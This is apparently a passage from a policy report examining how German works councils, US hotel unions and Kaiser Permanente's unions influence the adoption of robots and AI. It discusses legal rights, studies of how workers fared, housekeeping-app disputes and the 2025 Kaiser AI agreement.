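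The conciliation committee has an equal number of members from each side and a neutral chair, who votes only to break a tie. Its ruling replaces the agreement the two sides failed to reach, and the employer pays the committee's costs. Co-decision therefore lets a council delay a system but not block it for good. According to *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Covington, committee proceedings often delay projects substantially, and a council can also ask a labour court to halt a roll-out until the two sides have settled.

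The council's right over monitoring is broader than the Act's wording suggests. The Act covers devices "designed to monitor" behaviour or performance, but Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021) explains that the Federal Labour Court requires only that a device be suitable for monitoring. A camera installed purely to inspect welds falls under co-decision if it could also time the welder. Nearly all workplace software logs who did what and when, so a council can often bargain over a system that it has no right to refuse, though the bargaining is formally about surveillance. At Örebro, the Swedish repair shop, the union worried more about the loss of skill. On that issue, a German council has mainly a right to be consulted and a say over retraining.

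Under the Act, a dismissal is void if the employer never consulted the works council. The council may also object on certain grounds, for instance that the employee could stay after a reasonable amount of retraining. The employer can still dismiss the employee, but if the employee then sues, the objection usually obliges the employer to keep them on until the case ends. This is weaker than the power Findeisen and colleagues describe, a veto over dismissals that only a labour court can overrule.

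Parliament extended these rights to AI in the Works Council Modernisation Act, which took effect on 18 June 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implementation of Works Council Modernization Act including requirements for AI use*. A council may call in an outside expert at the employer's expense when its duties require one. Since 2021, it no longer has to prove that it needs an expert when it has to assess the introduction or use of AI, though it must still agree on the details with the employer. The law also made clear that employers must consult the council on working procedures that use AI, and that the council's right to co-decide selection rules still applies when AI helps to draft them.

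None of this gives a council co-decision over AI as such. According to Covington's guide, a tool that filters employees for redundancy could trigger the right over selection rules, but a general assistant for drafting and summarising normally would not. Employers must tell the council before using a system at work that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, but this adds only a right to information.

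### So-so automation

A works council could in theory lead a company to choose robots that are better for the company and its workers taken together. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just good enough to replace workers but raises productivity very little. Companies have a reason to buy it because they don't bear the displaced workers' losses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a welder costs a plant 100 a year and a robot does the same work for 95. The plant gains 5 by installing the robot. If the welder loses 30 through unemployment and a worse job afterwards, the plant and the welder are together 25 worse off, but the plant still buys the robot. If a council can make the plant bear 20 of the welder's loss, by retraining him or keeping him on, the plant would lose 15 by installing the robot and so would not buy it. A better robot that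 does the work for 60 would save 40, leaving the plant with a gain of 20 after it bears its share of the welder's loss.

By this reasoning, plants with councils should buy fewer mediocre robots, and the robots they do buy should raise productivity more. The simple rule for designs A and B left out the harm to other people. A council partly corrects this omission by making the company consider harm to employees, though not harm to anyone else.

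A council can also block robots that are worth having. If the welder is young and finds an equally good job within weeks, he might lose only 5. A robot that saves the plant 15 would then leave the plant and the welder 10 better off in total, but a council that still insisted on protection worth 20 would block it.

### Why companies grant too little power

Richard Freeman and Edward Lazear explained in *An Economic Theory of Works Councils* (1995) why most companies don't set up councils unless the law requires it, even if councils can raise productivity. In their theory, a council creates value in several ways. Management can open its books to the council to convince workers that a crisis is real, which makes them readier to accept sacrifices. Workers can tell management about problems they would hide if they feared for their jobs. Workers who feel secure also have more reason to learn skills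 useful only at that company. But the powers that produce these gains also strengthen workers when the two sides divide the proceeds.

An invented example shows the consequence. Let x be the council's power, from 0 to 1. The joint surplus of the company and its workers is

100 + 40x − 20x²

and the workers' share of it is 0.2 + 0.3x.

| Council power x | Joint surplus | Workers get | Company gets |
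|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.04 | 101.57 | 21.53 | 80.04 |
| 0.5 | 115 | 40.25 | 74.75 |
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

The joint surplus is largest at x = 1, but the company receives only (0.8 − 0.3x) times the surplus, which multiplies out to 80 + 2x − 28x² + 6x³. The slope of the company's share, 2 − 56x + 18x², reaches zero near x = 0.04. If the company decided alone, it would grant the council almost no power and forgo nearly all of the possible gain of 20.

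Letting workers set the level of their own power wouldn't solve the problem, because they would choose too much. If the scale in the example extended to 1.5, the surplus would fall back to 115, but workers would take 65 percent of it and end up with about 75 instead of 60. In principle, workers could also pay the company to agree to give them more power. Going from 0 to 1 gains them 40 and costs the company 20, so a payment of 25 would leave both better off. This would be difficult to arrange because the workers would have to promise never to use their new power to win the payment back.

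Freeman and Lazear concluded that the law has to set a council's powers, and that those powers should give it as little influence as possible over how the money is divided. If the workers' share in the example rose only a tenth as fast with the council's power x, to 0.2 + 0.03x, the company's preferred level of power would rise from 0.04 to about 0.88. German law partly fits this conclusion, since it bars councils from making agreements on pay that unions and employers normally settle in collective agreements.

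The theory shows that voluntary arrangements are likely to be too weak. It can't show that the powers in the German Act are at the right level, because nobody can observe the two curves. The surplus in the theory also includes only gains to the company and its employees. A council and a company could raise that surplus together by keeping prices high or shutting out job-seekers.

### How the robot study worked

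Findeisen and colleagues studied plants that bought their first robots. They used a German survey of about 15,000 establishments a year, which in 2019 asked about robots between 2014 and 2018. They treated a plant as a first-time adopter if it had no robots in 2014 and acquired some between 2015 and 2018. They linked the plants to social insurance records to follow each worker's jobs and wages, even after the worker had left the plant.

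The study covers production workers aged 25 to 60 who had been at their plant for at least two years before it adopted robots. The researchers paired each with a very similar worker at a plant that never adopted robots. Both workers in a pair had to be of the same sex, have the same contract type (full-time or part-time), and work in the same broad occupation and industry. They also had to match on whether they were German nationals and whether their plants had a works council. Their wages and experience had to be similar, as did their plants' size and general level of pay. This left 17,721 people in 718 plants, whom the researchers tracked from four years before adoption to three years after.

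The estimate compares two comparisons:

effect of the council = (A − B) − (C − D)

A is the change among workers whose council plant adopted robots, and B is the change among similar workers in council plants without robots. C and D are the same two changes in plants without a council. Each bracket is a difference-in-differences, which removes changes that were happening to similar workers anyway. Subtracting the second bracket from the first gives the difference between the effect of robots in plants with a council and their effect in plants without one.

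### What happened to the workers

Workers at plants that had a works council and adopted robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay at their plant than their counterparts at plants that did not adopt robots. This difference did not appear at plants without a council. It is considerable, given that about 12 percent of all the workers had left their original plant after three years.

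Most younger workers who left their plant found new jobs without much trouble, and councils had little effect on whether they had any job at all. Workers aged 55 and over had a harder time, and in plants without councils their chance of being employed anywhere fell by around 3 percentage points within three years. A council raised that chance by about 2 points, in a group where only about 2.5 percent were out of work three years after the robots came.

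On average, works councils made no difference to wages during automation, but workers in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5 percent more than they would have without a council. Their wages held roughly steady in plants with councils and fell in plants without them, perhaps because councils have a say in which pay grade a worker belongs to. Older workers' wages followed a similar pattern, but that estimate is imprecise. Both results apply only to people who stayed at the plant. In a shorter summary of the research, Findeisen and colleagues add that councils also held back earnings gains among employees outside production, so some of the protection for vulnerable workers may have come at the expense of their better-placed colleagues.

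The effect on retention appeared only where workers were easy to replace. The researchers ranked plants by the number of vacancies per job-seeker in the occupations and region that each plant recruited from. Councils clearly improved retention in the slackest quarter of these labour markets. Where recruits were scarce, plants with and without councils retained workers at similar rates. This makes sense, since a company that can't find welders has its own reasons to retrain the ones it has. A council's legal powers therefore matter most when workers have the least other leverage.

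Total employment changed in much the same way in robot-adopting plants with and without works councils, but those with councils made about seven fewer new hires in the half-year the survey covers, compared with an average of 14. Councils thus seem to have affected who held the jobs more than how many jobs there were, which is the familiar objection that worker representatives protect insiders. *Technologisation*, a press summary by the ZEW research institute, where Schlenker works, says that job cuts often accompany robots and that "works councils prevent this", which goes further than the results allow.

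### What happened to the robots

Findeisen and colleagues also compared robot-adopting plants with and without councils to see whether councils changed the technology. This simpler analysis adjusts for size, industry, age and the share of highly qualified staff, and covers a few hundred observations at most. They call the patterns descriptive, not causal.

Plants with works councils had about as many robots per worker as plants without them, but their share of "cage" robots, which work behind a fence, was 17 percentage points higher. Findeisen and colleagues treat cage robots as better, meaning more productive, because they tend to be large, versatile and highly productive, while robots that cost less than 50,000 euros are more often built to work alongside people. Plants with councils seemed to have fewer of these cheaper robots, but that difference could be due to chance. A council with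 co-decision over health and safety might also favour cage robots because the fence keeps workers from being hit. Someone who cares most about preserving a welder's skill might prefer a cheaper robot that works alongside the welder.

Productivity grew faster in plants with councils after they adopted robots. Value added per worker was about 0.11 log points higher in these plants before adoption and 0.26 log points, or roughly 30 percent, higher afterwards. The share of workers in training was 5 percentage points higher in plants with councils before adoption, nearly 15 points higher around the time of adoption, and 7 points higher afterwards. Low-skilled workers shared about equally in the increase, although only 18 percent of them had received any training in a given year before adoption.

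These changes are less certain than they look. Only the later productivity gap and the middle training gap are statistically significant, and a significant gap that follows an insignificant one doesn't prove that the gap grew. The first productivity estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, twice the apparent increase. The training spike is more believable than the productivity increase because it came at the expected time and because the law gives councils co-decision over retraining once new technology makes workers' skills inadequate. Findeisen and colleagues also suggest, following Freeman and Lazear, that workers are more willing to learn methods specific to their plant when they expect to stay.

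Faster productivity growth without more robots would be expected if councils filter out so-so automation. But fewer plants with councils should then adopt robots in the first place, and the study found no significant difference in adoption. It estimated that councils reduced the adoption rate by 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points, when the average rate was only 1.6 percent. Nobody has shown that councils hinder robot adoption, but the data are compatible with councils stopping most first robots or encouraging a few more.

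On the three checks, the German evidence is almost the reverse of that from the Nordic projects, where the demands are well documented but the results are not. The German records follow thousands of workers for years but don't cover negotiations, so they can't show whether any council changed a requirement. The mix of robots suggests, but doesn't prove, that the deployed systems differed. There is much stronger evidence that employees fared better, at least those already in the plant. Nobody measured whether customers, neighbours or the unemployed were better off.

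### Whether the council was the cause

Plants with councils tend to be larger and more productive than plants without them, and they pay more. The double comparison accounts for these and other differences as long as they matter equally with and without robots. It fails if some other feature of plants with councils protects workers specifically when the plants adopt robots.

Findeisen and colleagues tested some alternative explanations. They allowed large plants to follow a different path over time, and the results hardly changed. When they did the same for plants that were also investing in buildings or information technology, the estimated effect on retention built up more slowly and was larger but less precise. The matched workers' careers had moved in parallel before the robots arrived, which is also reassuring.

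Plants with councils are also more likely to have a collective wage agreement with a union, and neither the matching nor the extra tests took account of that. An agreement with fixed pay grades could by itself have prevented the wage cuts. Good management could also explain the results, since a company that gets on well with its council may be the kind that would retrain its welders anyway. The effect on retention is harder to attribute to other causes, because it disappears in tight labour markets, as the theory predicts, and a generally considerate management would presumably be considerate there too.

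Evidence from other countries makes it unlikely that employee representation keeps new technology out. In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023), Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini analysed more than 20,000 European establishments and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data analytics. Bigger, richer firms may be more likely to have both, so the three economists also compared Italian establishments just below and just above the threshold of 15 staff, beyond which employees have a right to representation. Firms on either side should be much alike, so a jump in technology use at the threshold would point to representation as the cause. This comparison didn't suggest that representatives block technology either, but Italian law long made dismissals riskier for employers at the same threshold, which could also push firms towards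 machines.

The evidence from Germany is more mixed. An earlier study of German establishments, *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, found that those with a works council had less digital equipment on average, but more where many employees did physically demanding work. If that is right, councils oppose some technologies and welcome others, and they would probably welcome a robot that lifts heavy parts.

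The broadest review is *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), by Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer. It covers both councils and workers' seats on company boards, and finds zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. Some of the best evidence comes from a German reform in 1994 that abolished workers' board seats in newly founded smaller stock corporations, while older ones kept theirs. Jäger, Schoefer and Jörg Heining found that wages barely differed between the two groups and that companies with workers on the board, if anything, invested more. No comparable reform has created councils in some plants but not others, which is why Jäger, Noy and Schoefer have called the effects of works councils "an open research question".

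Works councils can have small effects on average and still have a noticeable one when a company installs robots, because in most years it installs none and most of the council's powers go unused. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer also suggest that codetermination changes little because the laws give workers little real authority, which fits a system where the employer alone decides whether to buy the machine. The most reasonable estimate is that councils moderately soften the effects of automation on existing workers, mainly in slack labour markets, without visible damage to the company. It is plausible that they also make the company more productive, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

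### From robots to AI

How far these results apply to AI is uncertain. Installing a first robot is a single visible event that mostly affects production workers, whereas software can arrive in an update, change every month and affect the whole office. In OECD surveys in seven countries in 2022, workers in manufacturing and finance were more positive about AI's effect on their performance and working conditions when their employers had consulted staff about it. Those are workers' own reports, and employers who consult staff may also treat them better in other ways. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* links codetermination to more successful digitalisation, but the foundation belongs to the German union federation and exists partly to promote codetermination.

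The law may change. By July 2026, according to Covington's guide, the governing coalition wanted to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI while respecting co-decision, and expected employers and unions to develop proposals. In September, dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported that employers wanted faster procedures and limits on councils' involvement in certain cases, to give them more freedom to act in crises and restructurings. The metalworkers' union IG Metall replied that councils protect employees' health and rights and need strengthening, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026). By December the national union and employers' federations had a common position on the opportunities of AI but not on the role of codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

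According to Schulze (2026), in *Koalitionsvereinbarung vor Umsetzung*, the labour minister's draft law of November 2026 would strengthen codetermination but also let employers keep people on fixed-term contracts for longer. A company can shed these workers by letting their contracts run out, which leaves the council no dismissal to oppose. The robot study included only people with at least two years at the plant, so it is a poor guide to what a council could do for workers on fixed-term contracts.

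Employers' complaints about delay have some basis, since much of the councils' power under co-decision comes from their ability to delay. A faster procedure would not necessarily weaken councils if they kept the right to a ruling and had an expert from the start. But if the employer could go ahead alone after a deadline, co-decision would become consultation.

Even supporters of works councils see limits to bargaining plant by plant. Klengel (2026), who directs a labour-law institute at the same union-linked foundation, writes in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that councils do their best to reduce the risks of AI for their own workforces, but that standards that apply beyond a single company are indispensable in the medium term. Klengel is concerned with employees, but the argument is even stronger for customers and the public, whom no council represents.

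## Union agreements on hotel software and hospital AI in the United States

American employees have no equivalent of a German works council, so they usually need a union contract to get a say over new technology. But contracts run for several years, and an employer may bring in software that neither side had heard of when they signed. UNITE HERE, the main union for hotel workers, responded by winning a right to bargain again whenever new technology arrives. It has used that right mostly to change how hotels set up software they buy from other companies. At Kaiser Permanente, one of the country's largest health-care organisations, a group of unions asked for a say much earlier, before managers had decided what an AI tool should do.

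### How a ranking sends housekeepers back and forth

Hotel housekeepers used to get a list of rooms on a clipboard and clean them in whatever order they liked. Many now work from an app. Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks* describes one called HotSOS Housekeeping, which the travel-technology company Amadeus sells. The program ranks the rooms to clean using data on checkouts, early check-in requests and VIP guests.

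Such a ranking can keep a housekeeper moving between floors. Suppose she has six rooms to clean on two floors and starts on the twelfth floor. Each room takes 30 minutes, and moving her cart to the other floor takes five minutes.

| Room | Situation | Priority points | Ready after, if she follows the ranking | Ready after, if she finishes one floor first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1201 | VIP arriving | 60 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
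| 801 | Guest waiting to check in early | 50 | 65 minutes | 125 minutes |
| 1203 | Guest has left | 40 | 100 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 803 | Guest has left | 30 | 135 minutes | 155 minutes |
| 802 | Guest staying another night | 10 | 165 minutes | 185 minutes |
| 1202 | Guest staying another night | 5 | 200 minutes | 90 minutes |

If she follows the ranking, she changes floors four times. If she finishes the twelfth floor first, she changes floors once and is done 15 minutes sooner, but the guest who wants room 801 waits an extra hour. The ranking is useful because it takes guests' waiting time into account, but it ignores how far the housekeeper has to walk.

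UNITE HERE asked more than 100 housekeepers to record their daily assignments. Aramayo's *Written Statement of UNITE HERE* (2025), testimony to a US Senate committee by the president of the union's branch in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, describes one of these logs. A housekeeper with five rooms on one floor and six on another had to switch floors four times and change wings three more times. The union picked that log, so it doesn't show how common such assignments are. Elsa Roldan, a 64-year-old housekeeper on the Las Vegas Strip, told Proof News that she sometimes spent 20 minutes travelling through her hotel.

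The order of rooms also affects how tiring the work is. A room needs fresh linen and a deep clean after a guest checks out, but much less during a guest's stay. Housekeepers who can choose usually alternate between the two kinds of room to rest their muscles, but in some of the logs the checkout rooms were bunched at the start of the shift. According to Aramayo, housekeepers push carts weighing several hundred pounds and have the highest injury rate in hospitality.

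Luz Nuñez, who cleans rooms at a resort near Palm Springs, has to earn 420 "credits" a day, roughly one for each minute a room should take. When she found a "do not disturb" sign, she used to be able to spend the extra time on the next room. Now the app assigns her another room, and the credits don't account for extra work such as cleaning glitter out of carpets after a music festival. She told Proof News that she logs her legally required break but keeps working, a little more slowly, so the hotel's records show breaks she never took. Another worker at a similar resort, who gave only her last name, Flores, dismissed such complaints. She finds it handy to have her list on her phone and to request a bedsheet by tapping a button.

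Amadeus did not respond to Proof News's request for comment. In a promotional video, Amadeus claims that the app raises housekeepers' productivity "by double digits" and saves hotels an average of $166 per room per year. That is about 45 cents a day, which pays for about 75 seconds of work at $22 an hour, roughly the average hotel wage in early 2023. A housekeeper who loses 20 minutes to travel in a shift of 14 rooms loses about 86 seconds per room. This comparison is rough, because hotels don't clean every room every day and the claimed saving may already account for some walking, but it suggests that a badly configured app could easily cost a hotel as much as it saves.

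Aramayo blames the settings more than the software, calling the bad sequences "management decisions (or indecisions)". If that is right, a union can improve the system by bargaining with the hotel, even though another company wrote the software.

### From the Marriott strike to New York's new contract

UNITE HERE began a national technology programme in 2018. By then, Marriott had introduced a housekeeping app in five cities, and a union spokeswoman called the results "a wild-goose chase", according to Vanian's *How Unions Are Pushing Back Against the Rise of Workplace Technology* (2019). Marriott workers in eight cities went on strike that autumn, partly over technology. They wanted at least 180 days' notice before the company introduced new technology, as CBS News' *Technology, Housekeeping At Heart Of Marriott Hotel Workers Strike* reported. They got 165 days' notice and guaranteed training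 for anyone displaced by technology. The casino companies MGM and Caesars had accepted similar terms in Las Vegas earlier that year.

Marriott said little publicly, but it told Vanian that it had since modified the app to give employees more control over their daily assignments, and that it customarily asks staff for feedback on new procedures. The company and the union agree that the system changed, though Marriott did not credit the strike in its statement.

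The new contracts required the two sides to negotiate whenever the employer wanted to introduce new technology while the contract was in force, a process the union calls "midcycle bargaining". They did not set rules for particular technologies. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology* reports that the union had used the process more than 100 times by September 2026. Aramayo told the Senate committee that such clauses covered over two-thirds of the union's members, and that winning them had in several cases required a strike or the threat of one. These figures all come from UNITE HERE, and they count negotiations and members covered rather than measuring how much any hotel changed.

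The best-documented negotiations took place in Las Vegas. In 2019 the Culinary Workers Union, UNITE HERE's local branch, complained about HotSOS to the biggest employers on the Strip. At about a dozen meetings, housekeepers told managers what using the app was like. Ted Pappageorge, the branch's secretary-treasurer, recalled showing the company that it was losing efficiency as housekeepers crisscrossed the hotel. Like the Norwegian postal workers, the housekeepers knew something about the work that the people choosing the system did not.

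Even so, agreement took three years, which is odd if the ranking was wasting the hotels' own money. The loss may have been smaller than the union thought, or managers may have cared more about getting rooms ready quickly for important guests than about the housekeepers' time. They may also have given the housekeepers' reports too little weight.

Union officials say that under the agreements of late 2022, employers adopted a software feature that mostly keeps housekeepers near their usual stations. Housekeepers can choose the order of their rooms, and Roldan says she can also clean a vacant room that isn't on her list. The union got the app's location tracking turned off, but the app still records how long Roldan spends in each room and how long she takes to reach the next. She remains suspicious of it.

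Nearly all of this information comes from union officials and one member. The union would not name the hotels, though its newsletters mention a long dispute with MGM Resorts over HotSOS. Unions in other cities have since used the Las Vegas wording as a template.

New York's hotel workers have won stronger terms on paper. Their previous contract let employers introduce new technology unilaterally. The *Industry Wide Agreement Contract Summary* from their union, the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council, says that under the new contract, which runs from July 2026 to June 2034, employers must give 120 days' notice and bargain before making any change. That is 45 days less notice than at Marriott, but the explicit duty to bargain first matters more. Whether it amounts to co-decision depends on what happens if the talks fail, which the summary does not specify. Sweden's 1977 law also required employers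 to negotiate first, but they could then decide alone.

### What housekeepers would change

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and several other universities have worked with UNITE HERE to study a widely used room-assignment app, which they call UpKeep to keep its maker anonymous. Ben Begleiter, a research director at UNITE HERE, co-authored both studies described here.

The first study, *Designing for Wellbeing* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2023), involved 75 unionised housekeepers between 2020 and 2022. Sixty-nine attended one of three online workshops. The researchers then invited five who knew the app especially well to two individual design sessions each. In the first session, a housekeeper described her problems and what might help. The researchers drew her ideas as screens of an imaginary app, and in the second session she considered how each idea would work out with her colleagues,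 guests and managers.

All five housekeepers wanted to choose the order of their rooms. They also suggested that the app show how long ago a room was last cleaned and how far away it was. Supervisors could add a note explaining why they were assigning a rush job. If a housekeeper couldn't finish a room because she had no towels, she could tap a picture of the missing item, and the app would send the request to the right person and keep a record. One housekeeper asked whether the app could stop managers from breaking the union contract. The researchers drew a version in which the "assign room" button goes grey once a housekeeper has reached her limit.

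The second session was useful because it ruled out some of the ideas. Several housekeepers had first wanted a button to refuse extra rooms. When they saw it on the screen, they realised that they could not safely use it, because they could lose their job for refusing a supervisor. A colleague would also have to clean any room they refused. They kept the button only for overtime, where they had more freedom to say no. Other ideas had drawbacks that the sessions could not remove. A fuller record of extra work would help a housekeeper in a dispute over her workload, but it would also let her manager see more of where she had been all day.

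The designs remained mock-ups, and Spektor and colleagues acknowledge that such research does not always lead to anything tangible for participants. The most popular idea was to let housekeepers choose the order in which they clean their rooms. They found that UpKeep already allowed this, but most hotels had not turned it on. The union recruited the participants, who were not typical housekeepers. Most were active in changing their workplaces and understood the app well, while many housekeepers struggle with its basic functions.

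### One hotel where housekeepers choose the order

The second study, *Working Together* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2025), looked at a hotel where the union had won housekeepers a contractual right to choose the order in which they clean their rooms. In May 2023 the researchers spent three days at the hotel, a mid-sized one on the West Coast that had used UpKeep for 15 years. They interviewed 60 people, including 37 housekeepers and six housekeeping managers, and watched them at work.

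The hotel honours this right through workarounds. According to the later study, UpKeep had no direct feature for it, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that hotels only had to switch one on. The hotel gives every room the same number of priority points, so the software ranks no room above another. Housekeepers can also press "come back later" until they reach the room they want. In the two-floor example, equal points would let the housekeeper finish the twelfth floor before moving to the eighth. The software works as it does elsewhere, but the contract stops managers from enforcing its order.

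Managers still enforce other parts of it. Housekeepers must clean VIP rooms when the app assigns them, and must log each room as they finish it so that front-desk staff know which rooms are ready for waiting guests. When the researchers asked whether they sometimes saved up entries and logged several rooms at once, the housekeepers laughed and said yes.

The hotel also has a dispatcher assign extra tasks, which most hotels leave to the program. The dispatcher on duty knew all 38 housekeepers by voice and remembered their seniority and workload. This probably made assignments fairer, but some housekeepers complained that dispatching was slow and that their requests went unanswered. Letting housekeepers choose the order of their rooms did not solve other problems. One housekeeper's phone kept running out of battery, so she wrote her rooms on paper. At least a dozen workers preferred to phone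 or speak in person, often because the app required them to write in English. One of them pointed out that this had not been part of the job when the hotel hired her.

Giving hotel workers a say clearly passes the first check, because the contracts contain new requirements. It also passes the second in at least some places. The researchers saw the altered settings at one hotel, Marriott says it modified its app, and the union says the Las Vegas casinos did the same. But the changes mostly affect the software's settings and what managers may enforce. A hotel without a union can buy the same program and use the stricter settings.

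The evidence on the third check consists of accounts from people like Roldan, who says she is grateful to have some control back. Aramayo told the Senate that the agreements would "hopefully" help housekeepers avoid injury, but nobody has published figures showing that they do. The effect on injuries would not be hard to study, because all but the smallest American hotels have to log work injuries and the agreements took effect in different cities at different times. Economists could compare injury rates before and after in hotels with and without the agreements, much as they did with German plants and robots. They would also need to look at the effect on guests, who may wait longer for a room.

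UNITE HERE has also had some influence at an earlier stage. It works with Goodwrx, a company whose app offers hospitality workers temporary shifts at union wages and benefits and lets them choose which to accept. But Aramayo says vendors generally design hotel software to sell to companies that care about profit, and consider the workers' experience only as far as it helps make a sale. The Norwegian unions had the same problem with ready-made packages.

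### The Kaiser Permanente agreement

Kaiser Permanente is a non-profit organisation that insures and treats its 12.9 million members. It has more than 240,000 employees, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of them, including nurses, technicians and service staff. Kaiser and its unions have had a formal partnership since 1997, and an early agreement protected workers against layoffs when technology changed. That protection still applies, which made it easier to discuss AI without every conversation turning to jobs.

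The main account of the AI talks is *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026). The researchers observed the talks, but Kochan had also presented both sides with a plan for involving workers in technology decisions before bargaining began, and the negotiators later drew on it. The researchers could attend the unions' private meetings but not management's, and both sides could suggest changes to a draft of the report.

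At Kaiser, 17 union and 17 management representatives met six times between May and August 2025, for more than 150 hours in all. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before anyone argues over what to do, which can reveal solutions that meet both sides' needs. Management wanted to adopt AI quickly. The unions argued that involving workers early would save time, because staff could spot design flaws before they became expensive, and gave examples of tools that Kaiser had bought before consulting anyone who would use them.

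Unions and managers both favoured "early involvement" but disagreed about what counted as early. In a hypothetical case where managers want to cut the time nurses spend on paperwork, the unions would want nurses asked first whether paperwork was the problem, since they might be losing more time looking for equipment. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was when Kaiser began planning to introduce a tool, by which time it might, in this case, already have chosen transcription software. They worried about confidential dealings with vendors and about finding representatives with the time and expertise to judge unfamiliar products. One manager also warned that a contractual promise to involve workers from "inception" would lead to endless grievances, because new ideas and pilots start all over the organisation.

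The unions proposed joining the committees that already chose technology, but management objected that these committees dealt with financial and confidential matters. Union members also repeatedly asked for an inventory of the AI that Kaiser was already using. Management replied that this might not be feasible because so many parts of the organisation made their own purchases. This also makes it hard to give workers an early say, because headquarters can't consult them about purchases it doesn't know about.

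Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) sets out the terms for a top-level joint task force and a new role for workplace teams. Kaiser has more than 3,500 of these teams, in which staff and managers from one department discuss how to improve the work.

| Subject | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| National task force | Five union and five management members, in place within 120 days of ratification, to discuss large projects | It can recommend but not decide |
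| Workplace teams | Training in innovation, and a better database for their ideas | Who connects thousands of teams with the task force |
| Early involvement | Employees' input into the life of a technology | The stages "may include" identifying the problem and designing the solution |
| Monitoring | Kaiser will tell the union about new AI that monitors productivity or performance | Timing follows "local practice", and disputes stay with the local contracts |
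| Workers' judgement | AI must complement it, with people able to intervene | Only "as appropriate" |

The provision in the last row settled a dispute over who could override an AI recommendation. Management pointed out that the law already makes licensed clinicians responsible for their decisions. The unions, which also represent staff without licences, insisted that those workers' expertise should count too, so the two sides added "professional practice" to "clinical judgment".

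On this report's scale of voice, the agreement provides information and consultation. Kochan and colleagues call it a landmark but also say its statement of values sets no "clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails". Workers have firmer protections in the older agreement on layoffs and in local contracts, and the new agreement expressly preserves their right to bargain locally over the effects of technology.

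The task force could still matter a good deal if, unlike AT&T's technology committees, it includes the people who decide on technology. Few of Kaiser's negotiators made such decisions, and some union members wondered who did. To address this, the agreement states that the task force should include senior operational leaders and executives with experience in technology. Kochan and colleagues urge Kaiser to appoint the people who approve technology investments, which the agreement does not require.

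### After the strikes

The AI talks ended amicably on 22 August 2025, but the wage talks did not. The Alliance's unions held a five-day strike in October. UNAC/UHCP, a member union that represents nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii, began a four-week strike in January 2026. Kaiser pulled out of national bargaining and negotiated with each local union separately. The unions eventually accepted the raise Kaiser had offered in October, 21.5 percent over four years. In March 2026 the parties added the AI agreement to every local contract.

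Kochan and colleagues credit its survival to a shared commitment. It may also have survived because Kaiser gave up very little, since the company keeps every final decision. They also argue that the parties could not have reached such an agreement through traditional bargaining. That is plausible for a scheme that depends on cooperation among thousands of teams. But UNITE HERE won its notice clause at Marriott through a strike, and Hollywood's writers and actors obtained limits on AI after two long strikes in 2023. Those contracts are narrower than Kaiser's and easier to enforce.

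There is little sign of results so far. The deadline for the task force was summer 2026, and in July Kochan and colleagues still listed its launch among the next steps, along with basic AI training for the workplace teams. On 28 September, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* reported that Kaiser was upgrading its project database so that AI pilots would be visible across the organisation. This would partly provide the inventory the unions had asked for. The strikes also damaged the partnership the plan relies on, and the two sides agreed to meet within 90 days of ratification to discuss how to "reconstitute" it.

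Kaiser's agreement therefore changed how the company must make decisions. That meets at most half of the first check, because no particular AI tool has to meet a new condition apart from the general duty to complement workers' judgement. Kochan and colleagues do not identify any tool that Kaiser has redesigned or abandoned as a result. It is too early to apply the third check. Later, researchers could compare errors in care, time spent with patients and staff turnover between departments whose teams shaped a tool and departments that received the same tool without a say.

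The hotel agreements have achieved more so far, though they came later in the software's life. Housekeepers could point to a specific, obvious fault, and the hotels could fix much of it by changing a setting. Kaiser's unions are trying to influence tools that may not exist yet. This could bring larger benefits, but the unions have no equally specific change to demand.

### How common such clauses are, and whether employers obey them

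The best evidence on other workplaces is a 2025 survey of American union members. According to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), about 38 percent said their contract had at least one clause on automated management or surveillance. The most common clauses required employers to tell workers that such tools were in use. About a tenth of American employees belong to a union, so roughly 4 percent of the workforce knows of such protection in a contract.

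The survey covered six kinds of clause. About 1,460 people rated on a five-point scale whether they understood the tools and had meaningful input into how their employer used technology. Equitable Growth found that each additional clause was associated with a score 0.15 points higher for understanding and 0.21 points higher for input, after adjusting for demographics, sector and union. By that estimate, a member with all six would score about 1.3 points higher on input than a member with none.

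Some of the gap must have other causes. Before the adjustment, the figure for input was 0.31, so about a third of the raw association came from differences in who the members were and where they worked. A strong union may both win more clauses and get managers to listen outside the contract. Members who follow these matters closely are probably more likely both to know what is in their contract and to understand the tools. Members' feeling that they had input also doesn't prove that a system changed.

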